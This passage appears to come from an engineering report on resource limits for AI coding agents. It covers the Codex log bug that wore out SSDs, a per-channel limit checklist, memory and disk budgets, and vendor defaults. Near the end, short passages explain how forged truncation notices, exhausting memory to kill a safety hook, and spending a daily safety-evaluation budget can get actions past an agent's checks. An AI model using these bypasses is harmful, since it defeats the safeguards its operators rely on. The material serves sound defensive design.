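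The damage to a single user was modest. Fan's 37 TB used about 6% of the drive's guaranteed writes, or $6 of a $100 drive. *The 640 TB Silent Killer* (2026) quotes an estimate by The Register that all users together lost "low-single-digit millions of dollars" of drive life. At the same illustrative price, a loss of $2 million would require about 320,000 machines that each wrote as much as Fan's. Codex reportedly had 5 million weekly users, so this is possible, but it depends on how many left it running.

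*The 640 TB Silent Killer* also suggests that the real wear could reach several petabytes a year, because a drive rewrites more data internally than the computer sends it. The article gives no measurement of this. The larger figure also can't be compared with the 600 TB guarantee, because the guarantee and the standard counter on NVMe drives both count data sent to the drive.

### How a log with three limits kept writing

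When a user reports a problem with the `/feedback` command, Codex can attach recent log entries to help OpenAI diagnose it. OpenAI's developers originally kept these entries in a fixed-size memory buffer, which causes no disk writes. *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of the project's change history, records that on 3 March they made SQLite the preferred source of these entries in Codex's app server. SQLite is a small database engine that keeps its data in a local file. The same change set the app server's database log to TRACE, the most detailed level. When Fan reported the fault, TRACE was also the default for the command-line tool's database log.

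At this level, Codex recorded routine file openings and the full contents of network messages. TRACE entries made up 70.7% of the bytes in the stored log, and copies of telemetry events made up another 25.3%. Codex is written in Rust, and Rust programs commonly let users reduce logging through the `RUST_LOG` environment variable. The variable had no effect on the database, because the logging library allows a separate filter for each destination and the developers had hard-coded the database's filter.

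They had, however, expected the log to grow. Cunningham's change description *state*, from 18 February, sets a cap of 10 MiB on the entries for each conversation thread, and on each process's entries that belong to no thread. Codex enforces the caps by deleting old rows whenever a new batch puts a thread or process over its limit. In early March, other changes added a limit on the number of rows, which the developer called "a temp solution", and cut the retention period from 90 days to 10. None of these changes limited the total amount of data Codex wrote to the log.

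Cunningham had measured how long the deletions took, but he didn't report the number of bytes written. In a stress test with a tiny cap, 135 of 180 batches reached the cap, and the slowest batch took 9.1 milliseconds. He expected normal sessions to reach the real cap much less often, which was reasonable until TRACE logging arrived two weeks later.

In one 15-second period, Codex inserted 36,211 rows while the number of stored rows stayed at about 680,000. At that rate, it inserts more rows in five minutes than the log holds.

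SQLite's write-ahead log multiplied the amount of data written to disk. SQLite first appends each changed page, normally 4 KB, to the log and later copies it into the main database. A 200-byte entry can therefore cause 8 KB of writes, plus more for indexes and for the eventual deletion. Entries written in one batch share pages, which reduces the writes per entry. If the 15-second sample was typical of the 21 days, each new row accounted for about 8 KB of writes. Fan's 37 TB already includes these extra writes.

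The problem was the volume of entries that Codex inserted and soon deleted, not the use of SQLite. Apple's *Reducing disk writes* recommends SQLite for documents that change often, because the alternative may be to rewrite a whole file after every edit.

### Why size caps and free-space alarms missed it

A program that rewrites an entire 100 MB file every five seconds writes about 1.7 TB a day to the drive, yet the file never exceeds 100 MB. A cap on file size or the kind of disk quota described earlier doesn't stop this, and an alarm on free space doesn't go off. Codex's caps probably made the fault harder to notice, since an uncapped log would have filled many drives within weeks, and their owners would have looked for the cause.

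The writes do show up in the drive's own counter, which tools such as `smartctl` report as "Data Units Written" on NVMe drives. That number covers every program on the machine, but Linux also counts the bytes that each process and cgroup writes, which makes it possible to identify the program responsible.

### From the first report to the fixes

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 April | Issue #17320 reports sustained writes of 5–16 MiB a second |
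| 14 June | Fan opens issue #28224 |
| 22 June | The issue reaches the front page of Hacker News, and OpenAI releases version 0.142.0 with two fixes |
| 23 June | The Register covers the fault, OpenAI closes the issue after merging a third fix, and a user reports that the Windows desktop version still has the fault |
| 8 July | OpenAI releases version 0.143.0, which includes the third fix |

The April report already contained the essential evidence. Its rates amount to 0.45–1.45 TB a day, not far below Fan's. But the first fix came 73 days later, on the day the story spread. *OpenAI Codex silently writes 640 TB a year to users' SSDs* attributes the delay to people who checked the file size and free space and saw nothing urgent. That is plausible, but the article gives no evidence of how OpenAI ranked the report. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Codex has a bug that could kill your SSD* mentions several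 related reports since April.

The first two fixes stopped Codex from logging every network event and filtered out some of the noisiest sources. The third stopped it from storing log events forwarded by another logging system. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.143.0* (2026) gives the July release date.

Accounts of the repair usually give a reduction of about 85%. This figure seems to come from users' tests, as *The 640 TB Bug* (2026) reports, and not from a measurement that OpenAI published. The accounts also differ on whether it covers two fixes or all three. If it applies to Fan's machine, Codex would still write 96 TB a year, or over 260 GB a day, which is a lot for a diagnostic log. The drive would reach its guaranteed write limit after about six years. The often-quoted figure of 32 TB a year assumes eight hours of use a day.

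As of December 2026, no one seems to have published long-term measurements of the repaired versions. It is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the Windows desktop version or whether Codex now has a setting that reduces the database log. *The 640 TB Silent Killer* reported that Codex had no documented setting for this in June.

Users who couldn't upgrade had two main workarounds. One was a database rule that discards every new log entry, which leaves users without local diagnostics. The other was a link that redirects the database to `/tmp`, which helps only where `/tmp` is held in memory. On macOS and some Linux systems, `/tmp` is an ordinary folder on the drive, so the link moves the writes without reducing them.

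### What a write-rate limit would catch

*Beyond Token Budgets* (2026) proposes that an idle agent should write no more than 1 MB a minute. Fan's disk writes averaged about 1,200 times that, so even a rough check would have caught the fault within minutes. Codex's log had caps, but they didn't count writes. *Beyond Token Budgets* overlooks these caps when it argues that Codex had no budget for disk use at all.

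A similar limit already exists in macOS. In *[macOS 26] SQLite WAL write storm*, a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that macOS stopped the program after it wrote 3,864 KB a second for 556 seconds. The stated limit was 24.86 KB a second. Cursor wrote about 2.1 GB in those nine minutes, which is as much as the limit allows in a full day, so the limit seems to work as a daily allowance that a program can use up early. At Fan's rate, Codex would have exceeded it in less than two minutes. Yet the June article on Codex reports that the fault triggered no system alerts. Perhaps macOS didn't apply the limit to Codex, or it recorded the event in a diagnostic file that nobody opened.

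A daily or hourly allowance suits logs better than a cap on speed. The `io.max` setting for cgroups could hold a program below 20 MB a second, but it would also slow down a compiler that needs to write quickly for a minute. The host can instead count its own log writes separately from the output of the commands it runs. A guarantee of 600 TB, spread over five years, allows about 330 GB of writes a day. An allowance of 1 GB a day for logs would use 0.3% of that.

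When the log reaches its allowance, the host can drop detailed entries, count how many it dropped and tell the user. Reserving part of the allowance for errors makes sense, but errors need a limit too, because a failing program can repeat the same message thousands of times a second. The host can't discard data that the task depends on, such as the conversation history, so if that data reaches its limit, the host should pause and ask the user.

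### Disks that did fill

In *Disk space exhaustion when leaving Codex open*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains that the same log kept filling the disk. The user wrote a script that cleared the write-ahead log and ended the Codex processes that held it open. This suggests that the write-ahead log had grown, which can happen when SQLite can't finish copying changes into the main database. Another person in the thread instead had about half a terabyte of Docker build data from repeated test runs.

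A database file can also stay large after rows are deleted, because SQLite keeps the empty space for reuse. One Codex user shrank theirs from 27 GB to 73 MB by running SQLite's `VACUUM` command, which rebuilds the file without the empty space.

Checkpoints, which let a user review or undo an agent's changes, can take up even more space. Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop application, saves snapshots of a project in Git and doesn't clean up old ones automatically. According to issue #29388, the original report, one user had 140 GB of this data and reduced it to 5.7 GB by hand. The issue describes many separate snapshots, though *Beyond Token Budgets* refers to a "137 GB checkpoint blob incident", which sounds like a single file.

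A snapshot of an unchanged project takes up almost no disk space, because Git reuses identical files. But if a 500 MB data file changes on every turn and doesn't compress well, 280 turns can add 140 GB. Git's normal clean-up doesn't remove the old versions as long as a saved snapshot refers to them. The application first has to delete old snapshots, using a limit on their age, number or combined size.

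Cursor has a similar problem with the single database where it keeps chats, checkpoints and agent data. *State.vscdb grew from 3.1 GB → 97 GB (macOS)* describes one user's database, which grew by that amount over 66 days in 2026. `VACUUM` doesn't help, because the space holds real data. Another user's database shrank from about 13.7 GB to 23 MB after old entries were deleted, according to *Cursor IDE crash during agent work*. The AgentDoS audit also found that most of the storage operations whose data was never released were for operational records.

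The 97 GB database grew by about 1.4 GB a day, less than a thousandth of the daily writes on Fan's machine. That growth alone would cause little wear, but it could fill a small drive within months.

### A check of Claude Code

After the Codex reports, an author at the Japanese IT company Classmethod checked Anthropic's tools on one Mac and found nothing abnormal (*Do AI Coding CLI Tools Destroy SSDs?*, 11 July 2026). Claude Code's debug logs took up 2.8 MB and its file history 12 MB. Claude Desktop, the separate chat application, used 9.2 GB, mostly for a virtual machine.

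Most of this evidence concerns file sizes, so the check could have missed a fault like the one in Codex. The author also searched a week of macOS system logs for warnings about excessive writes by Claude and found none. The log search is better evidence, but it covers one machine, and the Codex case raises doubts about whether such warnings appear reliably.

Earlier versions of both tools did have problems, according to reports that Classmethod collected. One user's file history in Claude Code reached 300 GB. On another machine, Claude Desktop wrote 8–13 GB in an hour. That was 20 to 50 times the macOS threshold given in that report, which was about 99 KB a second averaged over a day.

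Claude Code also had a debug log that recorded every operation that took longer than 75 milliseconds. Once the log file was large enough, adding an entry took longer than that, so each entry led to another one about the slow write. In one case the logs grew to 42 GB in seven days. That is an average of 69 KB a second, below the 99 KB threshold, so the write-rate limit might never have triggered. A 1 GB cap on the log folder, however, would have stopped the growth on the first day if it was steady.

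## A checklist of limits for each input channel

In most of the cases so far, the software already had some kind of limit, but the limit came too late, measured the wrong thing or didn't cover every path. Four mistakes recur:

- The program checks the size after it has allocated the memory. OpenClaw compared a remote file with `maxBytes` only once the whole file was in memory.
- A per-item limit has no total limit alongside it. The download agent in the AgentDoS audit limited each download but never deleted the files.
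- A timeout stands in for a size limit. The same agent relied on its 30-second timeout to keep files small.
- One path has no limit at all. OpenClaw limited webhook bodies, remote files and attachments weeks before it limited error responses.

Codex's log is a less familiar case. Its caps limited how much the log stored, but nothing limited how much Codex wrote.

### The checklist

The checklist has a row for each input channel and a last row for the agent's own history, logs and checkpoints, which every channel adds to. A dagger (†) marks an entry supported by one of the cases, where either the lack of such a limit caused a fault or a measurement showed the need for it. The unmarked entries are engineering judgement. The numbers are also engineering judgement and suit the small host in the worked example below, except for the 64 KB and 5 seconds for unverified senders and the 8 KB for error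 responses, which come from OpenClaw's repairs.

| Channel | Size per item | Total | Time | Count or concurrency | Where to enforce it | At the limit | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages and webhooks | 64 KB before the host verifies the sender, 1 MB after † | 64 MB of memory for all open requests | 5 s before verification †, 30 s after | 32 unverified and 16 verified requests at once † | One shared reading function †, or a proxy | Reject the message and close the connection † | Send one byte a second |
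| Attachments | 10 MB as received †, 40 MB decoded | 500 MB on disk † | 60 s for the whole download † | 4 at once | Shared download function, after the sender check † | Reject the file and delete the partial copy | Send 11 MB with no declared length |
| Web pages | 5 MB after decompression †, 8 KB of an error response † | Saved files share the attachment total, and text counts towards the history † | 30 s for the whole transfer † | 4 at once, 100 per request † | Shared download function † | Close the connection and tell the agent | Return a 1 GB error page |
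| Repository files and archives | 1 MB per read, 1 GB per unpacked archive † | 4.5 GB for the workspace | 60 s per search † or extraction | 100,000 archive entries †, 2 levels of nesting | Extractor, with a disk quota beneath it † | Abort and delete what came out | Try 100,001 empty files in every format |
| Command output and processes | 30,000 characters for the model, 50 MB on disk | 2 GB of memory for all commands †, 500 MB of saved output | 10 minutes | 200 processes, one heavy command at a time | Cgroup and disk quota | Kill the whole group and report why | Leave a worker running after the tests end |
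| Tool results and repeated calls | 1 MB, with 30,000 characters for the model † | One token cap per session, which retries can't renew † | 60 s per call | 100 calls, plus a check for loops † | A gateway on the host † | Refuse the call, with a small reserve for recovery † | Return an error every time |
| History, logs and checkpoints | 4 KB per log entry | 50 MB of history †, 100 MB of logs and transcripts, 1 GB of checkpoints †, 1 GB of log writes a day † | Delete after 30 days | 50 checkpoints | The code that writes each store, with a disk quota beneath it | Compact the history, drop detailed log entries, delete old checkpoints | Rewrite a log whose size stays constant |

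A download's time limit has to cover the whole transfer, while a command's should leave out any time spent in the queue.

On a machine with several users, the host must also record each sender's share of these totals, because of the re-delegation problem from the AgentDoS audit. Network addresses are a poor way to identify senders. *API 04:2023 — Unlimited Resource Consumption*, a summary of OWASP advice for web interfaces, warns that attackers can easily forge these addresses and suggests tying rate limits to login tokens or device fingerprints instead.

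### A configuration for 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk

The default container in the AgentDoS audit had 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk. Assume that the host runs one agent and that all 10 GB are free.

An attachment often takes up more memory than its file size because the host holds it in several forms at once. For a 10 MB image, the host holds the raw file and commonly a 13.3 MB copy in base64, a text encoding that turns every three bytes into four characters, to send to a model. To check or shrink the image, the host also decodes it into pixels at about four bytes each. PNG images use the same DEFLATE compression as zip files, so the pixels could in principle take up a thousand times as much memory as the file. If the host checks the width and height in the image header before decoding and enforces a limit of 10 million pixels, this copy takes up at most 40 MB. One attachment can then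 take up 63.3 MB, and four at once can take up 253 MB.

The table applies the same calculation to the other channels. For web pages, the calculation includes a document tree of up to 100,000 nodes, at the 400 bytes per node used earlier for nested markup.

| Use of memory | Limit per item | At once | Memory for each, with all copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1 MB | 16 | 4 MB (pieces, joined body, and a parsed form of twice the size) | 64 MB |
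| Attachments | 10 MB | 4 | 63.3 MB (raw, decoded, base64) | 253 MB |
| Web pages | 5 MB | 4 | 50 MB (raw, decoded, 40 MB tree) | 200 MB |
| Files, command output, tool results | 1 MB | 8 | 3 MB (raw, decoded, copy for the history) | 24 MB |
| Conversation history | 50 MB | 1 | 100 MB (stored history, next request) | 100 MB |
| The agent program itself | | 1 | 300 MB | 300 MB |
| All commands together | | | | 2,000 MB |
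| Operating system and other programs | | | | 800 MB |
| **Sum** | | | | **3,741 MB** |

About 259 MB is left. Copies not listed in the table will use some of it. For example, a language that stores text at two bytes per character doubles the size of the base64 copies, which adds 53 MB for four attachments. Unverified senders add about 2 MB.

A host can easily set the wrong limits if it counts only file sizes. By file size alone, the four attachments would appear to need 40 MB, less than a sixth of the real figure. If a host accepted 16 attachments at once, each up to 20 MB and up to 80 MB when decoded, that row alone would need 2 GB and the sum would no longer fit.

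Any such count will miss some copies, so the agent program also needs its own memory limit as a backstop. The first six rows total 941 MB. With a cgroup limit of 1,100 MB for the agent, 2,000 MB for its commands and 800 MB for everything else, the total is 3,900 MB. If the host has undercounted, the agent crashes but the other programs on the machine keep running.

The command limit is high enough for ordinary work, including nearly all the test commands in the Haiku runs that Zheng and colleagues measured, but not for the pydicom run, whose peak memory use exceeded this machine's total memory. The agent would have to run those tests in smaller groups, or the user would have to move the job elsewhere.

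If images stay in the history as base64, three full-size attachments nearly fill the 50 MB history limit. When the task no longer requires an image, the host can replace it with a short description and a file path.

Disk space needs the same treatment:

| Use of disk | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace, with build products | Quota | 4.5 GB |
| An archive during unpacking | 100 MB archive + 1 GB of contents | 1.1 GB |
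| Package caches | Quota | 1.0 GB |
| Attachments and downloads | 50 × 10 MB | 0.5 GB |
| Saved command output | 10 × 50 MB | 0.5 GB |
| Checkpoints | Quota | 1.0 GB |
| Logs and transcripts | 100 MB × 3 | 0.3 GB |
| Swap space for commands | Quota | 0.5 GB |
| **Sum** | | **9.4 GB** |

Logs and transcripts count at three times their size because rebuilding an SQLite database to reclaim empty space can temporarily need extra disk space equal to twice the database's size. Separate quotas keep one store from blocking another, so the agent can still save the conversation if a dependency fills the package cache.

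The configuration applies to the whole host, so all sessions share the same limits. Only the memory for history has to grow, by 100 MB for each extra agent, and the margin has room for two more. Six agents would fit if each had a history limit of 25 MB, but this would leave a margin of only 59 MB. They would still share the 2 GB for commands and wait in the same queue.

### What to tell the agent when content is cut

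A limit that protects the machine can still cause errors if the agent isn't told that some of its input is missing. Suppose a test run prints 400,000 characters and ends with a list of three failures. If the host silently keeps only the first 30,000 characters, the agent sees passing tests and reports success. Similarly, if 140 files use a function but a search stops at 100, an agent that renames the function in those 100 files breaks the other 40 and treats the job as done.

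The most destructive case is a file that the host cuts on reading and the agent then writes back whole. Everything after the cut is gone. Anthropic describes two protections in Claude Code. The editing tool replaces one exact piece of text and leaves the rest of the file alone. Where Claude has to read a file before editing it, a partial view doesn't count as a reading. (Newer models can edit some files unread, so for them the first protection matters more.)

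Silent truncation also causes retries, even without an attacker. Half a JSON document doesn't parse, and an agent that sees only a syntax error may reasonably blame a network fault and repeat the call. The host then cuts the new result at the same place. If the agent fetches the same 10,000-token fragment ten times and resends every copy with each later call, the fragments add 550,000 input tokens to the run, even though each result is within the limit.

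A useful notice gives the agent enough information to choose a different next step. For a long test log, it might read:

```
result: cut by the host
command: finished, exit code 1
shown: first 10,000 and last 20,000 of 412,355 characters
reason: limit of 30,000 characters per result
full output: .agent/output/17.txt, until the session ends
```

The second line matters because a long output and an unfinished command call for different responses. An agent can search the saved log for failures, but if the host killed the command, the missing results were never produced. With a bounded read, the host often doesn't know the full length of the output, so the notice should give the size as "more than 5 MB" rather than present the amount kept as the total. If the command ran out of memory, the notice should also give the peak memory use, as AgentCgroup's message does.

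Claude Code now saves long output to a file and gives Claude the path and a short preview. An earlier copy of Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* says that long output was "middle-truncated", which keeps only the beginning and the end. Saving the output lets the agent search for one line without repeating a ten-minute build. The saved files take up disk space, so they need a total size limit and a deletion date to keep them from accumulating indefinitely.

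A hostile file or web page can imitate the notice and direct the agent to another address for "the rest". The host should therefore put the real notice in a separate field of the tool result, one that the content can't write to. The model may still follow a forged notice, but the standing instructions can then include where genuine notices appear.

### Tests at the boundary

A test that sends a file far over the limit and sees a rejection proves little, as the OpenClaw attachments showed. These tests check when the host stops as well as whether it does:

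- One byte over. Send exactly 10,000,000 bytes, which the host should accept, and then 10,000,001. Do the same with the total: fill the attachment store to one byte below its limit and send two bytes.
- No declared length. Send an oversized file in chunks, with no Content-Length header, and then again with a false header that promises 1 KB. The host should stop at the same byte each time.
- A slow sender. Deliver one byte a second. The host should close the connection when the deadline for the whole body passes, even though data is still arriving. For commands, use a program that prints one character a minute.
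- A large error response. Return a 404 code with a body of 1 GB. The host should read its 8 KB and hang up. The test server can count what it managed to send, which will be somewhat more because of network buffers.
- Many small items. Send 10,000 empty attachments, an archive with 100,001 empty files, and one request that names the same small page 1,000 times. None of these approaches a size limit.
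- Simultaneous items. When the store has room for one more file, send two at the same moment. A host that checks the space and reserves it in separate steps may accept both.
- A compressed response. Serve 1 MB that expands to 1 GB.
- A new session. Fill half of each total, restart the agent and fill the other half. A limit that starts afresh will let the test continue.

Each test needs to run against every handler, plugin and file format, because gaps are likely to be in the ones that weren't tested. Each run should record peak memory, bytes received, files and processes left behind, whether a second user's request still works, and what information the agent received about the failure. Tests should run in a container with hard limits, because a failing test can exhaust the machine.

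Developers also need to test that each limit is in force. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, before version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, a timeout written as `1e6` could silently become 1 instead of a million. Claude Code also ignores a memory limit that it can't read as a size, such as `4e9`, so commands run without the cap that the user thinks they have. Developers can check the memory limit in a few seconds by running a command that allocates slightly more memory than the limit allows.

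### What OWASP recommends

About half of OWASP's 15 recommendations for LLM10:2025 deal with load, and the rest mostly with model theft and governance. Besides the size checks, timeouts and caps on actions mentioned earlier, OWASP recommends user quotas, a limit on queued actions, monitoring for unusual consumption, and graceful degradation, where an overloaded system keeps partly working instead of failing completely. An example from the checklist is dropping detailed log entries while keeping errors. The recommendations contain no numbers, so a team could follow them all and still set an attachment limit too high for its server.

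OWASP's older list for web interfaces, API4:2023, is more concrete. As quoted in *Unrestricted Resource Consumption*, it names eight limits, and an interface is vulnerable if even one is missing. Most of them have a direct counterpart here:

| OWASP's limit | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Execution timeouts | Time per command, call and transfer |
| Allocable memory | Cgroup limits on commands and on the agent |
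| File descriptors | Open connections and files |
| Processes | Processes per command |
| Upload file size | Size per attachment |
| Operations in one request | Pages or tool calls per message |
| Records per response | Rows that a database tool may return |
| Spending with outside providers | Token or dollar cap per session |

File descriptors, the numbers that an operating system assigns to open files and connections, need more attention than the checklist gives them. Linux commonly limits a process to 1,024 by default. A thousand slow connections can use them up while taking almost no memory, and the agent then can't open its own files.

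The API4 list also counts a limit as faulty if it is too low. Some evidence supports this for coding agents. In Anthropic's tests, tight memory limits made agents fail tasks they could otherwise complete.

Neither list includes a limit on total stored data, how long a system keeps it or the number of bytes written. This omission matters little for a web interface that discards each request after answering it, but for an agent it leaves out all 14 full-lifecycle flaws in the AgentDoS audit, as well as Codex's log. A team that already follows API4 could start with the last row of the checklist.

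### Documented limits in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI

The makers of the three best-known command-line agents publish defaults that look similar at first. The figures come from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* and Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*. (A notice from Google says that Antigravity CLI would replace Gemini CLI on 18 June for unpaid and Google One users, so some readers will have a different program.)

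| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a command | 2 minutes by default, 10 at most, then usually continues in the background | The model can set a timeout; the host waits up to 5 minutes at a time for a background terminal | 5 minutes without output |
| Output that reaches the model | Read-back of 30,000 characters, adjustable to 150,000 | A token budget per stored result | 40,000 characters |
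| Limit on repetition | Turns per sub-agent, if the user sets one | 6 agent threads at once, one level deep | Unlimited turns by default, with loop detection on |

A sample Codex configuration from OpenAI sets the token budget at 12,000, though it's unclear from the sample whether this is the default. At four characters per token, the limits for Claude Code and Gemini CLI are about 7,500 and 10,000 tokens. The three companies' limits are similar, and the checklist's limit of 30,000 characters is in line with them.

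The time limits differ much more than their listed values, because a command that reaches its timeout in Claude Code normally moves to the background and keeps running. In an unattended session, Claude Code stops it after another 30 minutes, or 10 in some scripted runs. In a local session that a person works in, it has no time limit, presumably because the person can stop it and would be annoyed if a long build were killed after two minutes. But a hung test can then stay in memory for as long as the session lasts. Users can disable background tasks so that commands stop when they reach the timeout.

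Gemini CLI measures time without output instead of total elapsed time. A long build that reports its progress can therefore finish, but a loop that prints a line every minute can run forever. Codex's documented five-minute limit applies to each wait for new output, so it doesn't stop the process either. None of these three defaults is equivalent to the ten-minute kill in the checklist.

Claude Code also stops any command whose output passes 5 GB. This limits disk use, and Claude Code streams the output to a file, so it doesn't need to hold it in memory. On the small host above, however, two background commands that each stop just short of 5 GB would fill the disk, so the configuration sets a limit of 50 MB per command. A user can approximate that limit with a quota on the folder where Claude Code keeps its output files.

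Claude Code has an optional memory cap on Linux and Windows Subsystem for Linux. It applies to the combined memory of all commands in a session, as the worked configuration requires, and a value of `2G` would closely match that configuration's limit. However, if Claude Code can't create the cgroup, commands run without a cap, and the reason appears only in the debug log. When the kernel kills a command for exceeding the cap, the result doesn't mention the cap, so Claude has to guess the cause.

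Claude Code can run hooks, which are user-written checks that approve or block an action. Anthropic always exempts hooks from the memory cap because an attacker might otherwise fill the memory until the kernel killed a hook, and the action it was blocking could go ahead.

The Codex documentation lists more limits on calls and retries. A call to an MCP tool can take up to 60 seconds, and a tool server has 10 seconds to start. Codex retries a failed request to the model up to 4 times and an interrupted stream up to 5 times. OpenAI doesn't say whether the two kinds of retry are nested. If they are, one model call could lead to 5 × 6 = 30 requests, counting first attempts. The default maximum of six agent threads wouldn't fit on the small host with its 50 MB histories.

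Stored data gets the weakest protection. Codex limits the size of its transcript file only if the user sets `history.max_bytes`. Gemini CLI deletes chats after 30 days and can also limit their number, but doesn't by default. An age limit doesn't cap how much data can accumulate before it is deleted. One Cursor user's database grew by 1.4 GB a day, and at that rate 30 days of data would take up 42 GB.

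### Shipped features and proposals

Documentation for smaller agents sometimes describes limits that don't exist yet. ZeroClaw, which limits itself to 20 actions an hour, has a page on resource limits that is marked "Proposal / Roadmap" and states that the agent has "no resource caps". The commands and settings on the page are only proposals, so a user who copied them into a configuration file might get no protection.

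The page for NullClaw, a similar agent, covers nearly the same material in the present tense, saying that NullClaw "tracks heap usage and kills operations that exceed limits". But the page also has a table of implementation priorities, from memory monitoring down to disk limits, that matches ZeroClaw's almost word for word. One page was probably adapted from the other. It is unclear which of NullClaw's limits have shipped, so a user would have to test each one.

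Both pages give sample limits of 512 MB for the whole agent, 128 MB per command and ten subprocesses. Ten commands using 128 MB each would need 1,280 MB, so the total limit would rightly stop them after the fourth. The per-command limit is more doubtful because it is well below the memory that some package installations and test suites added in Zheng and colleagues' measurements. It may suit the assistant tasks and very small computers that NullClaw is designed for.

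The sample code has gaps too. Both projects show a memory counter wrapped around the program's own allocator, which misses memory that a compiler or test suite allocates in a separate process. A cgroup can count that memory. ZeroClaw's sample function takes a memory limit as a parameter but never uses it, and its "CPU timeout" measures elapsed time, so it would also stop a command that was only waiting for the network. These are minor flaws in a proposal, but they could easily end up in a release if nobody ran a boundary test.

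OpenParallax's *Resource & Rate Limiting* names the source file behind each of its limits, so the limits are more likely to be real. The agent may take up to 30 actions a minute, make 25 rounds of tool calls per message and run ten sub-agents at once, each for up to 15 minutes. The rate limit alone would still allow 43,200 actions a day. OpenParallax also stops restarting a program that has crashed five times within 60 seconds. The checklist's memory backstop needs this limit, because an agent that the kernel kills for reloading an oversized history would otherwise restart, load the same history and be killed again.

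OpenParallax also has a budget for safety checks. It uses a language model to evaluate some risky actions, at most 100 times a day by default, and the count is kept across restarts. Once the budget is used up, the agent blocks further actions of this kind if the `fail_closed` setting is on. If the setting is off, the agent allows them with "reduced confidence", so an attacker could trigger 100 harmless evaluations to get the next action through without one.
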